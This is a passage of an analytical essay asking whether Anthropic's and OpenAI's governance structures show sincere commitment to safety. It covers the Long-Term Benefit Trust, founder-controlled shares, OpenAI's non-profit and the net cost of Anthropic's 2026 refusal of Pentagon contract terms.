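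Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer (2001) showed in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* that even a selfish founder may choose non-profit status for this reason. Suppose good care costs a nursing home $50,000 a year for each resident and poor care costs $40,000. Families can't tell which they are getting. They would pay $66,000 if they were confident of good care and $50,000 if they expected poor care. Giving poor care also brings the founder guilt and legal risk equivalent to losing $6,000.

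The founder of an ordinary company would save $10,000 by giving poor care, more than the $6,000 it would cost him, so he gives poor care. Families expect this and pay only $50,000. After subtracting $40,000 for providing the care and the $6,000 cost of giving poor care, he is left with $4,000. The founder of a non-profit can spend a surplus only on perks, such as a nicer office, which are worth half as much to her as cash. Poor care would bring her perks worth $5,000 at a cost of $6,000, so she gives good care. Families pay $66,000 for good care, which costs $50,000 to provide. The $16,000 surplus is worth $8,000 to her, twice what the other founder gets. Her choice to run a non-profit is good evidence about the care but no evidence about her motives, since she chose it for gain.

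### Public benefit corporations and foundation owners

A public benefit corporation offers much less reassurance than a non-profit, because it can pay all its profits to shareholders. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to weigh the public purpose against profit. In a listed company, shareholders who sue must hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that this legal form lets directors consider the public's interests but doesn't make them accountable to the public.

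A company can also change or drop its public purpose. In its 2021 charter, Anthropic promised to develop AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement" (Willison, 2026). It has since reworded this, and its purpose is now the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Either version is broad enough to justify almost any decision. Elon Musk's xAI began in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada and gave up that status the following year.

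Investors seem to expect public benefit corporation status to cost them little. When Veeva, a listed software company, asked its shareholders in 2021 to approve becoming one, about 99 per cent of votes cast were in favour. Shareholders who expected a large loss would have had reason to vote against it. Those who voted in favour may have recognised how little the law would require.

Foundations that own companies have much more power. In Denmark they control several large businesses, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose's *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004) found that listed Danish companies with foundation owners performed at least as well financially as others. Giving a foundation control need not ruin a business, although founders may be more likely to hand over control when the business is already strong. In 2025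 Novo Nordisk's foundation showed that its control was real by forcing out most of the company's independent directors after a disagreement over how quickly to renew the board. However, it did this to improve commercial performance.

Google DeepMind has no comparable protection. Its founders spent years asking Google for a legal structure that would make the laboratory more independent, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. Google already owned DeepMind and had little to gain by agreeing.

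### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders gave some of their power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. They wrote an early version of it into their first investment documents in 2021 and announced the current version in 2023. The Trust has seats for five trustees, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees elect their own successors to one-year terms.

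The trust owns a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, written by outside lawyers who helped design the trust and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, says the trust would at first elect one director out of five, then two and finally three. Each step depended on time passing or on the company raising enough money. The trust also receives advance notice of certain major decisions. By the time Anthropic listed on the stock market, the trust could elect four of seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

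Anthropic expected the trust to stay out of everyday business and concentrate on extreme risks, for example by making sure that leaders had good reason to test a model for catastrophic dangers before releasing it. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot directly dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. But the board appoints the chief executive, so the four directors whom the trust elects could dismiss him if they agreed.

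In 2023 Anthropic said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. It called the trust an experiment and wanted to be able to fix a bad design. That is a sensible reason, but investors could also use the rule to weaken a trust that was costing them money.

### Who can overrule whom

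The prospectus added another powerful group. On the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
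| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The single Class F share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote however many new shares Anthropic issues. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote it, so Dario Amodei cannot control the company alone. If fewer than four agree, the share generally follows the votes of Class A shareholders, according to Libnanews' *Who controls the votes after he enters the stock exchange?* (2026). After the listing, each founder also had about 1.6 per cent of the total vote through ordinary shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which gives the seven about 61 per cent if they vote together.

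Zvi Mowshowitz, on TheZvi, concludes from the prospectus that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through Class F, and that together with the employees they can overrule the trust. The filing's cover only partly supports the first claim. Class F decides general shareholder votes, including the election of three directors, but has no vote on the four directors the trust chooses. If the founders and the trust disagreed about who should be chief executive, the trust's directors would have a majority on the board. The founders run Anthropic because they hold its top jobs, which the board lets them keep.

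Mowshowitz's second claim depends on the rules for changing the trust. Anthropic says on the cover that employees vote on "certain limited matters", but does not list them there. stol.it's *Anthropic plant vor Börsengang Gründerstimmenmehrheit* reported before the filing that employees would have a deciding vote on certain questions. An employee vote, together with the 2023 rule that lets large shareholder majorities change the trust, makes his reading plausible. If he is right, the founders would need their staff's support against the trustees. That is a stronger protection than a founders' veto, but much weaker than an independent trust. Employees who owned valuable shares might side with the founders in the kind of dispute that Anthropic created the trust for.

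The founders could eventually lose their power. Libnanews reports that if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The trust would keep its right to appoint some directors, and ordinary shareholders would elect the rest. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace the whole board at once.

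Anthropic added founder control late in its preparations for the listing. The first of its seven draft prospectuses left control with the trust, and a later draft added the founders' share, according to a lawyer's comparison in The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Anthropic justifies the change by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. A founder who cared only about power would have wanted the same share. The trust is better evidence of sincerity, because such a founder would have had little reason to let outsiders choose most of the board.

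### OpenAI's non-profit

OpenAI began with a structure that protected its mission more strongly than Anthropic's does. In 2019, when the non-profit needed more money than donors would give, it created a company that could take investment but remained under the non-profit's control. The company capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and anything beyond the caps belonged to the non-profit. The directors had no duty to make money for investors.

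On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the main investor, offered to hire them. Many of them owned valuable equity and would soon have a chance to sell some of it. Altman returned five days later, and only one of the directors who had dismissed him kept a seat. In TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, recalls telling investors and clients who asked that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. That would reassure an investor, but it should worry anyone who relies on the trust to remove a reckless chief executive.

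The board was not clearly defending OpenAI's mission when it dismissed Altman, although the episode is often cited as proof that money defeats a mission lock. A law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Staff may also have supported Altman because the board explained itself so badly. Even so, the directors had undisputed legal power to dismiss him but could not make the decision last a week. Employees can restrain a reckless company by threatening to resign, but here they used that threat to overturn a decision by the body responsible for the company's mission.

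In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would end the non-profit's control of the business. It dropped that part in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. That October it turned the business into a public benefit corporation and removed the caps on investors' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general also required directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions.

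OpenAI's mission protection therefore survived partly because public officials could enforce it. Anthropic's has no equivalent outside enforcer. Its trust exists to restrain the company and its shareholders, but Anthropic's lawyers wrote in 2023 that the company itself, and groups of shareholders with large enough long-term holdings, could enforce the trust's terms.

### What a lock costs and what it brings in

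The most obvious cost of such a structure is a lower share price, since investors may pay less for a company that could put something else before their profits. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic warns that its structure could lead to decisions that reduce the value of its shares. Such a structure may also slow decisions that require notice to trustees or a vote of independent directors, though nobody seems to have measured this at Anthropic. The founders also take on some risk of losing their jobs.

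The benefits are substantial. Anthropic says the structure could hinder unwanted mergers and shareholders' attempts to remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. A buyer for a company worth more than $1 trillion is hard to imagine, so the protection matters more against dissatisfied shareholders than against a takeover. The trust may also reassure business customers and recruits who doubt the founders' promises, but the available figures don't separate its effect from that of Anthropic's wider reputation.

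Founders bear only part of the cost of founder control. Suppose it lowers the value of a $1 trillion company by 5 per cent, or $50 billion. Founders who own a tenth of the shares lose $5 billion and other shareholders lose $45 billion, but the founders get all of the control. They might therefore want it even if it harms the company overall. The timing also favoured the founders, whereas Cloudflare's founders are in court after trying to add similar control seven years after their company listed, according to The Legal 500.

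Founder control can also protect a company from pressure to be more careful. The Straits Times reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who raised the issue at annual meetings. Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta's votes protected the company from that pressure. Anthropic's founders could use their share to resist investors who want faster releases, but they could use it equally well against those who want slower ones.

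### Looking for a discount in Anthropic's share price

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted in June that Anthropic's public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the shares. PitchBook gave Anthropic's governance 8 out of 10 before the prospectus appeared, but said the final score could be from 5.5 to 8.5, partly because nobody yet knew whether the founders would have control.

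Anthropic sold about 155 million more shares than it had planned, at a price $5 above the top of its original range. Investors ordered about six times the number available, and the first day's close was well above PitchBook's estimate of $79, according to The National. The price swung widely over the next two weeks, but Anthropic's governance didn't change, so it can't explain those swings.

Estimates of Anthropic's value fell before the listing. Prospective buyers thought it might be worth up to $2 trillion in early October, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). They cut this to $1.4–1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances, and to $1.2–1.3 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. These cuts seem to have had causes other than the plan for founder control, which the press had revealed in late September, before the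 $2 trillion estimate. However, investors learned more about the structure from the prospectus on 26 October.

The structure could still have lowered Anthropic's share price. If it reduced the company's value by 10 per cent, the shares that closed at $97.17 on the first day would otherwise have closed at about $108. Investors could still have ordered six times the supply, because a low enough price would attract them despite the structure. The size of any discount is uncertain because there is no otherwise identical company without a trust or founders' share to compare Anthropic with.

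The later price won't settle the question either. Many existing shareholders could not sell at first, which may have supported the price. PitchBook expects 2027 to be the weakest year in its forecast as those restrictions end. The trust and founder control might also push the price in opposite directions if investors dislike one and welcome the other. Researchers would need to compare many companies with different structures, or study a surprise change in one company's structure on a day with no other important news.

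OpenAI's restructuring is more direct evidence. In 2025 SoftBank led an investment of up to $40 billion that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. Investors were evidently willing to withhold billions over the old arrangement. But SoftBank paid in full after a restructuring that left the non-profit in control of the board. The capped returns and the complicated structure probably bothered investors more than the non-profit's control did. If so, a structure that protects the mission but leaves profits uncapped, as Anthropic's does, may do little to deter investors.

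### Giving the shares away

Each of Anthropic's seven founders held about 240 million shares before the listing, worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price. A founder who kept the pledge to give 80 per cent to charity would give away about $16 billion and have about $4 billion left.

Although the pledge isn't binding, some gifts are already final. Financial Express reports that donor-advised funds hold 4.6 million shares on which Dario Amodei still votes. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity, and the donor can recommend where the money goes but can't take it back. At the offer price, those shares were worth about $380 million, roughly 2 per cent of his holding. A published schedule of further gifts, or a contract that a charity could enforce, would make the rest of the pledge much better evidence.

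A founder who gives away shares gives up the chance to spend the money on himself. He may still gain status as a philanthropist and influence over the causes he funds. He also keeps control of Anthropic, because the weight of the Class F share does not depend on how many other shares the founders own. The main limit is that at least three founders may have to keep a minimum number of shares, as CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO* reported in September. Employees may even gain votes by giving, because their Class E votes are, according to Mowshowitz, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

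A sincere pledge can also leave a founder just as eager for Anthropic to grow. If he plans to spend $16 billion on curing diseases, doubling the share price would let him spend $32 billion. That would give him an unselfish reason to want higher sales, which could conflict with caution as easily as greed does. The pledge is fairly good evidence that personal wealth isn't the founders' main aim, but weak evidence that they would accept a large commercial loss for safety.

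Anthropic itself is also setting aside 5 per cent of its shares for the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). That would be worth about $55 billion at the offer price, counting only existing shares. If Anthropic issues new shares for the fund, all shareholders will bear the cost in proportion to their holdings, and the founders' portion will be only about a tenth. The fund will have money for good causes, but Mowshowitz reports that its shares will carry no votes, so it will have no say in how Anthropic behaves.

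### Whether the lock has ever held

A mission lock proves its strength when it makes a company give up money that its managers or owners wanted. When Unilever bought the American ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave the company's social mission to an independent board. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever responded the next year by selling the Israeli business to a local company that continued the sales. The board sued, failed to get a court order stopping the deal, and later settled. Like OpenAI's directors, the board had used its power openly, but the people with the money got what they wanted another way.

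Anthropic's trust has no comparable public record. It has appointed directors, but it is not publicly known to have stopped a release or overruled the founders. The company's managers chose to delay its next model in November, so the delay doesn't show whether the trust could have forced them to. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That promise relies on restraint by the people the trust is supposed to check.

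Critics doubted the trust long before the listing. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* said the trust's legal agreement, which Anthropic had not published, might immediately show that the trust had no real power. The essay also warned that power inside an AI company may not match what is on paper, as OpenAI had shown. More recently, a business ethics professor in *What should I say publicly about accountability of frontier* called the trust the best remaining way to hold an AI company's founders to their mission, but feared that the founders would have more control than the trust after the listing.

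Defenders can reply that a good safeguard rarely needs to be used. If managers know that the board would reject a reckless release, they won't propose one, and outsiders will see no conflict. Outsiders would also see no conflict if the safeguard were ineffective, so the absence of conflict is weaker evidence against the trust than critics suggest.

The absence of public clashes between Anthropic's trust and its managers is evidence that the trust is powerless, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often a working trust would cause a clash. Suppose a working trust would have a 10 per cent chance of causing one each year, and a powerless trust would never cause one. A working trust would then have a 73 per cent chance of going three years without a clash, so someone who began 50 per cent confident that the trust worked should be 42 per cent confident after three years without one.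 If the yearly chance were 30 per cent, their confidence should fall to 26 per cent. Critics who think Anthropic has often taken reckless decisions will expect frequent clashes and treat their absence as strong evidence that the trust doesn't work. People who think its managers are already careful will expect very few clashes, so their confidence should fall less.

If Anthropic published the trust's full legal agreement and a yearly account of the trustees' advice, including advice that managers rejected, outsiders could better judge whether the trust deters managers from plans it would oppose or is too weak to influence them. A record showing that managers dropped a profitable plan because the trust's directors objected would be much stronger evidence of the trust's influence, especially if those directors kept their seats afterwards.

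## Working out the net cost: Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the American military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without a human decision. The government responded by trying to cut Anthropic off from every federal agency and defence contractor. Dario Amodei could cite this dispute when he promised that November that Anthropic would not bend to political pressure. Admirers treat the refusal as proof of sincerity, and critics call it a publicity stunt. Anthropic sued, and its executives gave the court estimates of the company's expected losses, so outsiders can estimate the cost of this sacrifice better than they can for most others.

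### How to calculate a net cost

The net cost of an act is its gross cost minus each private benefit multiplied by the chance of getting it:

net cost = gross cost − (p₁ × b₁ + p₂ × b₂ + …)

Each b is a benefit and each p is its probability. Any uncertain part of the gross cost is also multiplied by its probability. The figures should reflect what the company knew when it decided, and should be measured against its best alternative. If the result is above zero, the act was a net sacrifice.

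People who do this calculation can easily mistake a windfall for a plan, by counting customers whom nobody expected when the company decided.

Another mistake is to compare a refusal with an option that no longer exists. Suppose a company called Northgate has a contract that earns it $100 million, and the customer insists on new terms that would cut this to $60 million. If Northgate walks away, it gives up $60 million, because the old terms are no longer on offer.

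It is also a mistake to credit a refusal with growth that had other causes. If Northgate's sales were rising by 10 per cent a month before a refusal and keep rising at that rate, they will more than triple within a year, but the refusal will have added nothing.

Finally, a refusal that is a net sacrifice for the company can still be a net gain for the chief executive who announces it. Anthropic's founders own about a tenth of the company and would bear only that share of any loss, while the chief executive gets most of the praise for a brave refusal. The totals below are for the company only.

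### From the contract to the ban

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's rules for military users were looser than its ordinary ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had not treated these limits as a security problem, and had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting.

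That autumn the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to a new internal AI platform and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In emails to the Pentagon, Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" term in every AI contract.

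Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted unrestricted classified use that week, according to Just Security's *Big Tech’s Moment of Truth on AI Safety*.

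A supply-chain risk is normally a supplier that could expose military systems to enemy sabotage or infiltration. The government had never publicly applied this label to an American company under the defence procurement law that Hegseth first used, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026).

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

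OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, as Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) notes. Sam Altman soon admitted that the timing "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The military still depended on Claude. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, writes that the military used the model in its attack on Iran on 28 February, less than a day after the president's order.

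### One win and one loss in court

The government had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company had to bring two cases. This is why news reports seem to disagree about who won. Some describe a judgment for Anthropic in August, others say in October that the case was still going on, and both are right.

| Court | What Anthropic challenged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Federal district court in California | The president's order, the ban on contractors and a designation under a defence procurement law | Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August |
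| Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) | A separate designation under a 2018 law on supply-chain security | The judges upheld it by two to one on 25 September |

Judge Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. She noted that after the ban, the Pentagon kept negotiating with the company it had called a danger, and told Anthropic "we are very close here". The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) decided that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on regulation.

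The two courts also disagreed about how much control Anthropic had. Lin found that the military restrictions existed only in the contract, since Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. The Washington majority thought Anthropic could enforce them through training, so that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that Congress meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

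On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged them to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the judges would probably agree to Anthropic's request. Until they do, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. The wider ban on doing business with Anthropic is no longer in force. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that it may still be unclear whether contractors can use Claude for administrative tasks that indirectly support military work.

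### What Anthropic said it could lose

The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists the estimates that Anthropic's executives gave the California court in March.

| Possible loss | Executives' estimate |
|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million a year |
| All public-sector business expected in 2026 | More than $500 million a year |
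| Sales to defence contractors and similar firms | 50 to 100 per cent |
| Revenue across the whole company in 2026 | "multiple billions of dollars" |

They also described particular deals. One partner had switched to a rival's model for a project at the Food and Drug Administration, which cost Anthropic an expected $100 million or more. Talks worth about $180 million with financial firms were in trouble, another customer had paused a $15 million contract, and a financial technology company had halved a $10 million one. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it.

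Anthropic was asking for urgent protection, so its executives had reason to choose high figures. Its lawyer gave the judge a much wider range for the harm to 2026 revenue, from hundreds of millions of dollars to billions, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*. The executives also made their estimates after the ban, when Anthropic knew the government had carried out its threats. But that was less than two weeks after the refusal, so the estimates are probably close to what the company would have expected in February if it had taken the threats seriously.

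### Downloads, supporters and later revenue

Consumers sided with Anthropic almost at once. Claude became the most popular iPhone app on 28 February, and two days later it led American downloads across all phones, according to the research firm Sensor Tower's figures in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. It had never beaten ChatGPT before. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775 per cent on the Saturday after OpenAI's deal. These figures don't measure how much money Anthropic gained, because people can download and use Claude for free.

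Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was among the researchers who asked to take part, according to beSpacific's *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War, Peter B. Hegseth* (2026). Their support suggests the refusal helped Anthropic's reputation among people it would like to hire, although signing a brief is much easier than changing jobs. Microsoft (2026) also backed Anthropic's request for an emergency order, but it sells Claude to its cloud customers and so stood to lose from the ban.

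Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times. Combined with the quarterly growth rates in the amended prospectus, that implies revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. The dispute broke out two months into the first quarter, and sales more than doubled in the next, but these totals alone don't show that the dispute caused the increase.

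Most of the growth must have come from something other than the dispute. If businesses brought in about 80 per cent of revenue in both quarters, in line with PitchBook's estimate, sales to consumers rose by about $1.4 billion between the first and second quarters, and sales to businesses by about $5.5 billion. Even if the dispute caused all the consumer growth, it would account for only a fifth of the total. Consumers visibly welcomed the refusal, while the known reactions from businesses were mostly anxious.

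New products better explain the business growth. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, was already bringing in billions of dollars a year at the time of the dispute, according to an article republished by LightSource. Anthropic also kept releasing new models, which gave consumers reasons besides the dispute to sign up. Researchers could isolate the effect of the refusal by comparing sign-ups in the United States, where the dispute was front-page news, with those in countries where few people heard of it.

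### The argument that it was publicity

George Landrith, who runs a conservative policy institute, makes the case against Anthropic in the Washington Examiner's *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR*. He writes that the Pentagon had asked only for lawful uses, and that the government says mass surveillance of Americans is illegal. In its policy, the Pentagon also disavows weapons that fire without human involvement. Anthropic therefore already had the protection it claimed to be fighting for, he argues, and its "loss" became a "branding coup" just as interest grew in its stock market listing. His argument is stronger because the contract was small for a company with sales of several billion dollars a quarter.

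Landrith had already taken a side, having led a coalition letter that asked Hegseth to cancel the contract and treat Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, agrees with Anthropic that chatbots are too unreliable for weapons. But she still blames the company, telling the Associated Press that it had done more than any other to exaggerate what the technology could do, and "now, all of a sudden, they want to be for real".

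The claim that the law already banned mass surveillance is weaker than it sounds, because, as the Internet Governance Project points out, agencies can legally buy Americans' location records, browsing histories and financial data and use AI to combine them into detailed profiles. Anthropic asked for a clause against bulk collection of Americans' publicly available information, and the Pentagon refused. Landrith's point about weapons is stronger, because the military says it keeps people responsible for the use of force, and no weapon yet decides to kill entirely on its own. But the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy without Anthropic's agreement, which it would need to change a contract.

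The Pentagon's resistance does not prove that it planned to do either thing. Officials objected to giving any supplier a veto over military decisions, and they might have fought just as hard over a restriction they never expected to matter.

The timing also counts against the publicity theory. Both prohibitions were in the military contract long before the dispute, when hardly anyone outside the Pentagon would have noticed them. Amodei also offered to help move the Pentagon to another supplier, which would have ended the relationship quietly. But he published a long essay on surveillance and autonomous weapons in January and gave the *New York Times* an interview on the subject in February, while the negotiations were still going on.

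The main difficulty with the theory that Anthropic refused the terms to attract subscribers is that the penalties were severe, possibly costing billions of dollars, and the public's reaction was hard to predict. Just Security wrote before the deadline that taking the business Anthropic was turning down seemed rational for a rival from a narrow commercial point of view. Apple's refusal to help the FBI in 2016 was also a discouraging precedent, because more Americans sided with the government than with the company.

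### The total as Anthropic could have expected it

On 26 February, Anthropic's best alternative to refusing was to accept the Pentagon's terms and keep the government's business. A compromise like OpenAI's might have been possible, but it would have saved roughly the same revenue, so the gross cost of refusing would be similar.

The estimates below are for 2026, in millions of dollars. They assume that 60 per cent of lost revenue would have been profit and that each new subscriber would pay $20 a month for ten months. They also assume that each researcher who joined or stayed because of the refusal is worth $4 million, as in the Northgate example. The chance of wider penalties is the chance that the government would scare off commercial customers as well as cancel its own contracts.

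| | Low cost | Middle | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government revenue lost | 150 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance of wider penalties | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Commercial revenue lost if they happen | 500 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Expected loss of profit | 165 | 570 | 1,425 |
| Chance of gaining 1 million subscribers | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| Expected profit from them | 120 | 60 | 12 |
| Researchers gained or kept | 50 | 20 | 5 |
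| Saving on staff | 200 | 80 | 20 |
| **Net cost** | **−155** | **430** | **1,393** |

The expected result therefore ranges from a gain of about $155 million to a loss of about $1.4 billion, with a middle estimate of a $430 million loss. Starting from the middle column, at least three of the five assumptions would have to change to their low-cost values for the refusal to produce a gain, so it was probably a net sacrifice.

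That conclusion depends mostly on whether Anthropic believed the threats. If it was sure they were a bluff, the middle case becomes a gain of $20 million, because the benefits of $140 million would exceed the $120 million in profit lost on government work. Anthropic had some reason to doubt the threats, since the government had not publicly used the label on an American company before, and Hegseth was threatening to call Anthropic both a security risk and essential to national security. But a chance of just over 2 per cent that wider penalties would follow is enough to turn the middle case into a net sacrifice. It is hard to believe that Anthropic's leaders thought the chance was lower than that when the defence secretary had threatened them in person and set a deadline.

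Even if the threats were credible, the refusal could still have been a disguised investment if Anthropic expected a very large reward from customers. In the middle case, it would have needed to be certain of about 4.1 million new subscribers. It had no reason to count on nearly that many, because its app had never led ChatGPT in American downloads. The same money could have come from businesses if the refusal raised Anthropic's sales by about 4 per cent of their yearly rate at the time. That is not an absurd hope for a company whose customers value caution, and internal forecasts from February would show whether anyone at Anthropic held it.

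The table leaves out everything after 2026. Anthropic had expected its public-sector business to grow to several billion dollars over five years, so a lasting ban would cost more than the figures shown here. A better reputation could also last for years, and there is no good way to tell which effect Anthropic thought was larger.

### The total as it turned out

Anthropic escaped the worst of the penalties because Judge Lin blocked the wider ban within a month. But it lost its Pentagon business and may have lost some or all of the deals its executives described. If all of those deals failed, and the customer who halved its contract never restored it, the losses would come to about $300 million. Nobody outside the company knows how many other customers quietly went elsewhere.

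The next table covers roughly the period to the end of September 2026. Figures are again in millions of dollars, with the same assumptions about profit and staff. Anthropic's total revenue in the second and third quarters was about $28.6 billion.

| | Best case | Middle | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government revenue lost | 100 | 200 | 500 |
| Commercial revenue lost | 105 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Lost profit | 123 | 300 | 1,200 |
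| Share of total revenue due to the refusal | 4% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Profit from it | 686 | 172 | 34 |
| Saving on staff | 200 | 80 | 20 |
| **Net cost** | **−763** | **48** | **1,146** |

The net result could be anywhere from a gain of about $760 million to a loss of about $1.1 billion. The middle case is close to zero, which is $380 million better for Anthropic than the middle case of what it could have expected.

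With the middle figures for everything else, Anthropic made money from the refusal if it brought in more than 1.3 per cent of the company's later revenue, and lost money if it brought in less. The quarterly accounts can't show which happened, because a popular new model or a price change could easily move sales by more than 1 per cent.

About 3 million extra people paying $20 a month for six months would bring in 1.3 per cent of revenue. Anthropic could come close to answering the question by publishing how many people first subscribed in the weeks after 27 February, how many would have been expected from the earlier trend, and how many of those new subscribers were still paying in September.

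## Which sacrifices still say something about motive

Outsiders rarely see a company's forecasts, so they usually have to judge a safety sacrifice by asking which of its circumstances would have deterred a commercially motivated company.

### What puts off a commercial company

Secrecy removes most of the return from reputation. In the earlier model, an act brings back a fixed 20 plus up to 100 from reputation, and a sincere company values the safety at 50. Suppose the act costs 75. If everyone can see it, about 82 per cent of commercial companies imitate the sincere ones, and observers can be only 55 per cent confident that a company that acts is sincere. If outsiders have only a one-in-ten chance of finding out, reputation is worth at most 10. A commercial company would then recover at most 30, so it would not act. A sincere company would add the 50 it places on safety, for a total of up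 to 80, so it would. Anyone who later discovered the act could be sure that the company was sincere. If the act cost 100, neither type would do it in secret, so secret sacrifices tend to be smaller than public ones.

Volvo comes close to this case, because it ran its corner crash tests for about two decades before an American rating rewarded them. Anthropic's delay of the first Claude is a less clear example. The company did not advertise the delay at the time, but Dario Amodei has since told the story, and if he expected to tell it one day, the delay was not really secret.

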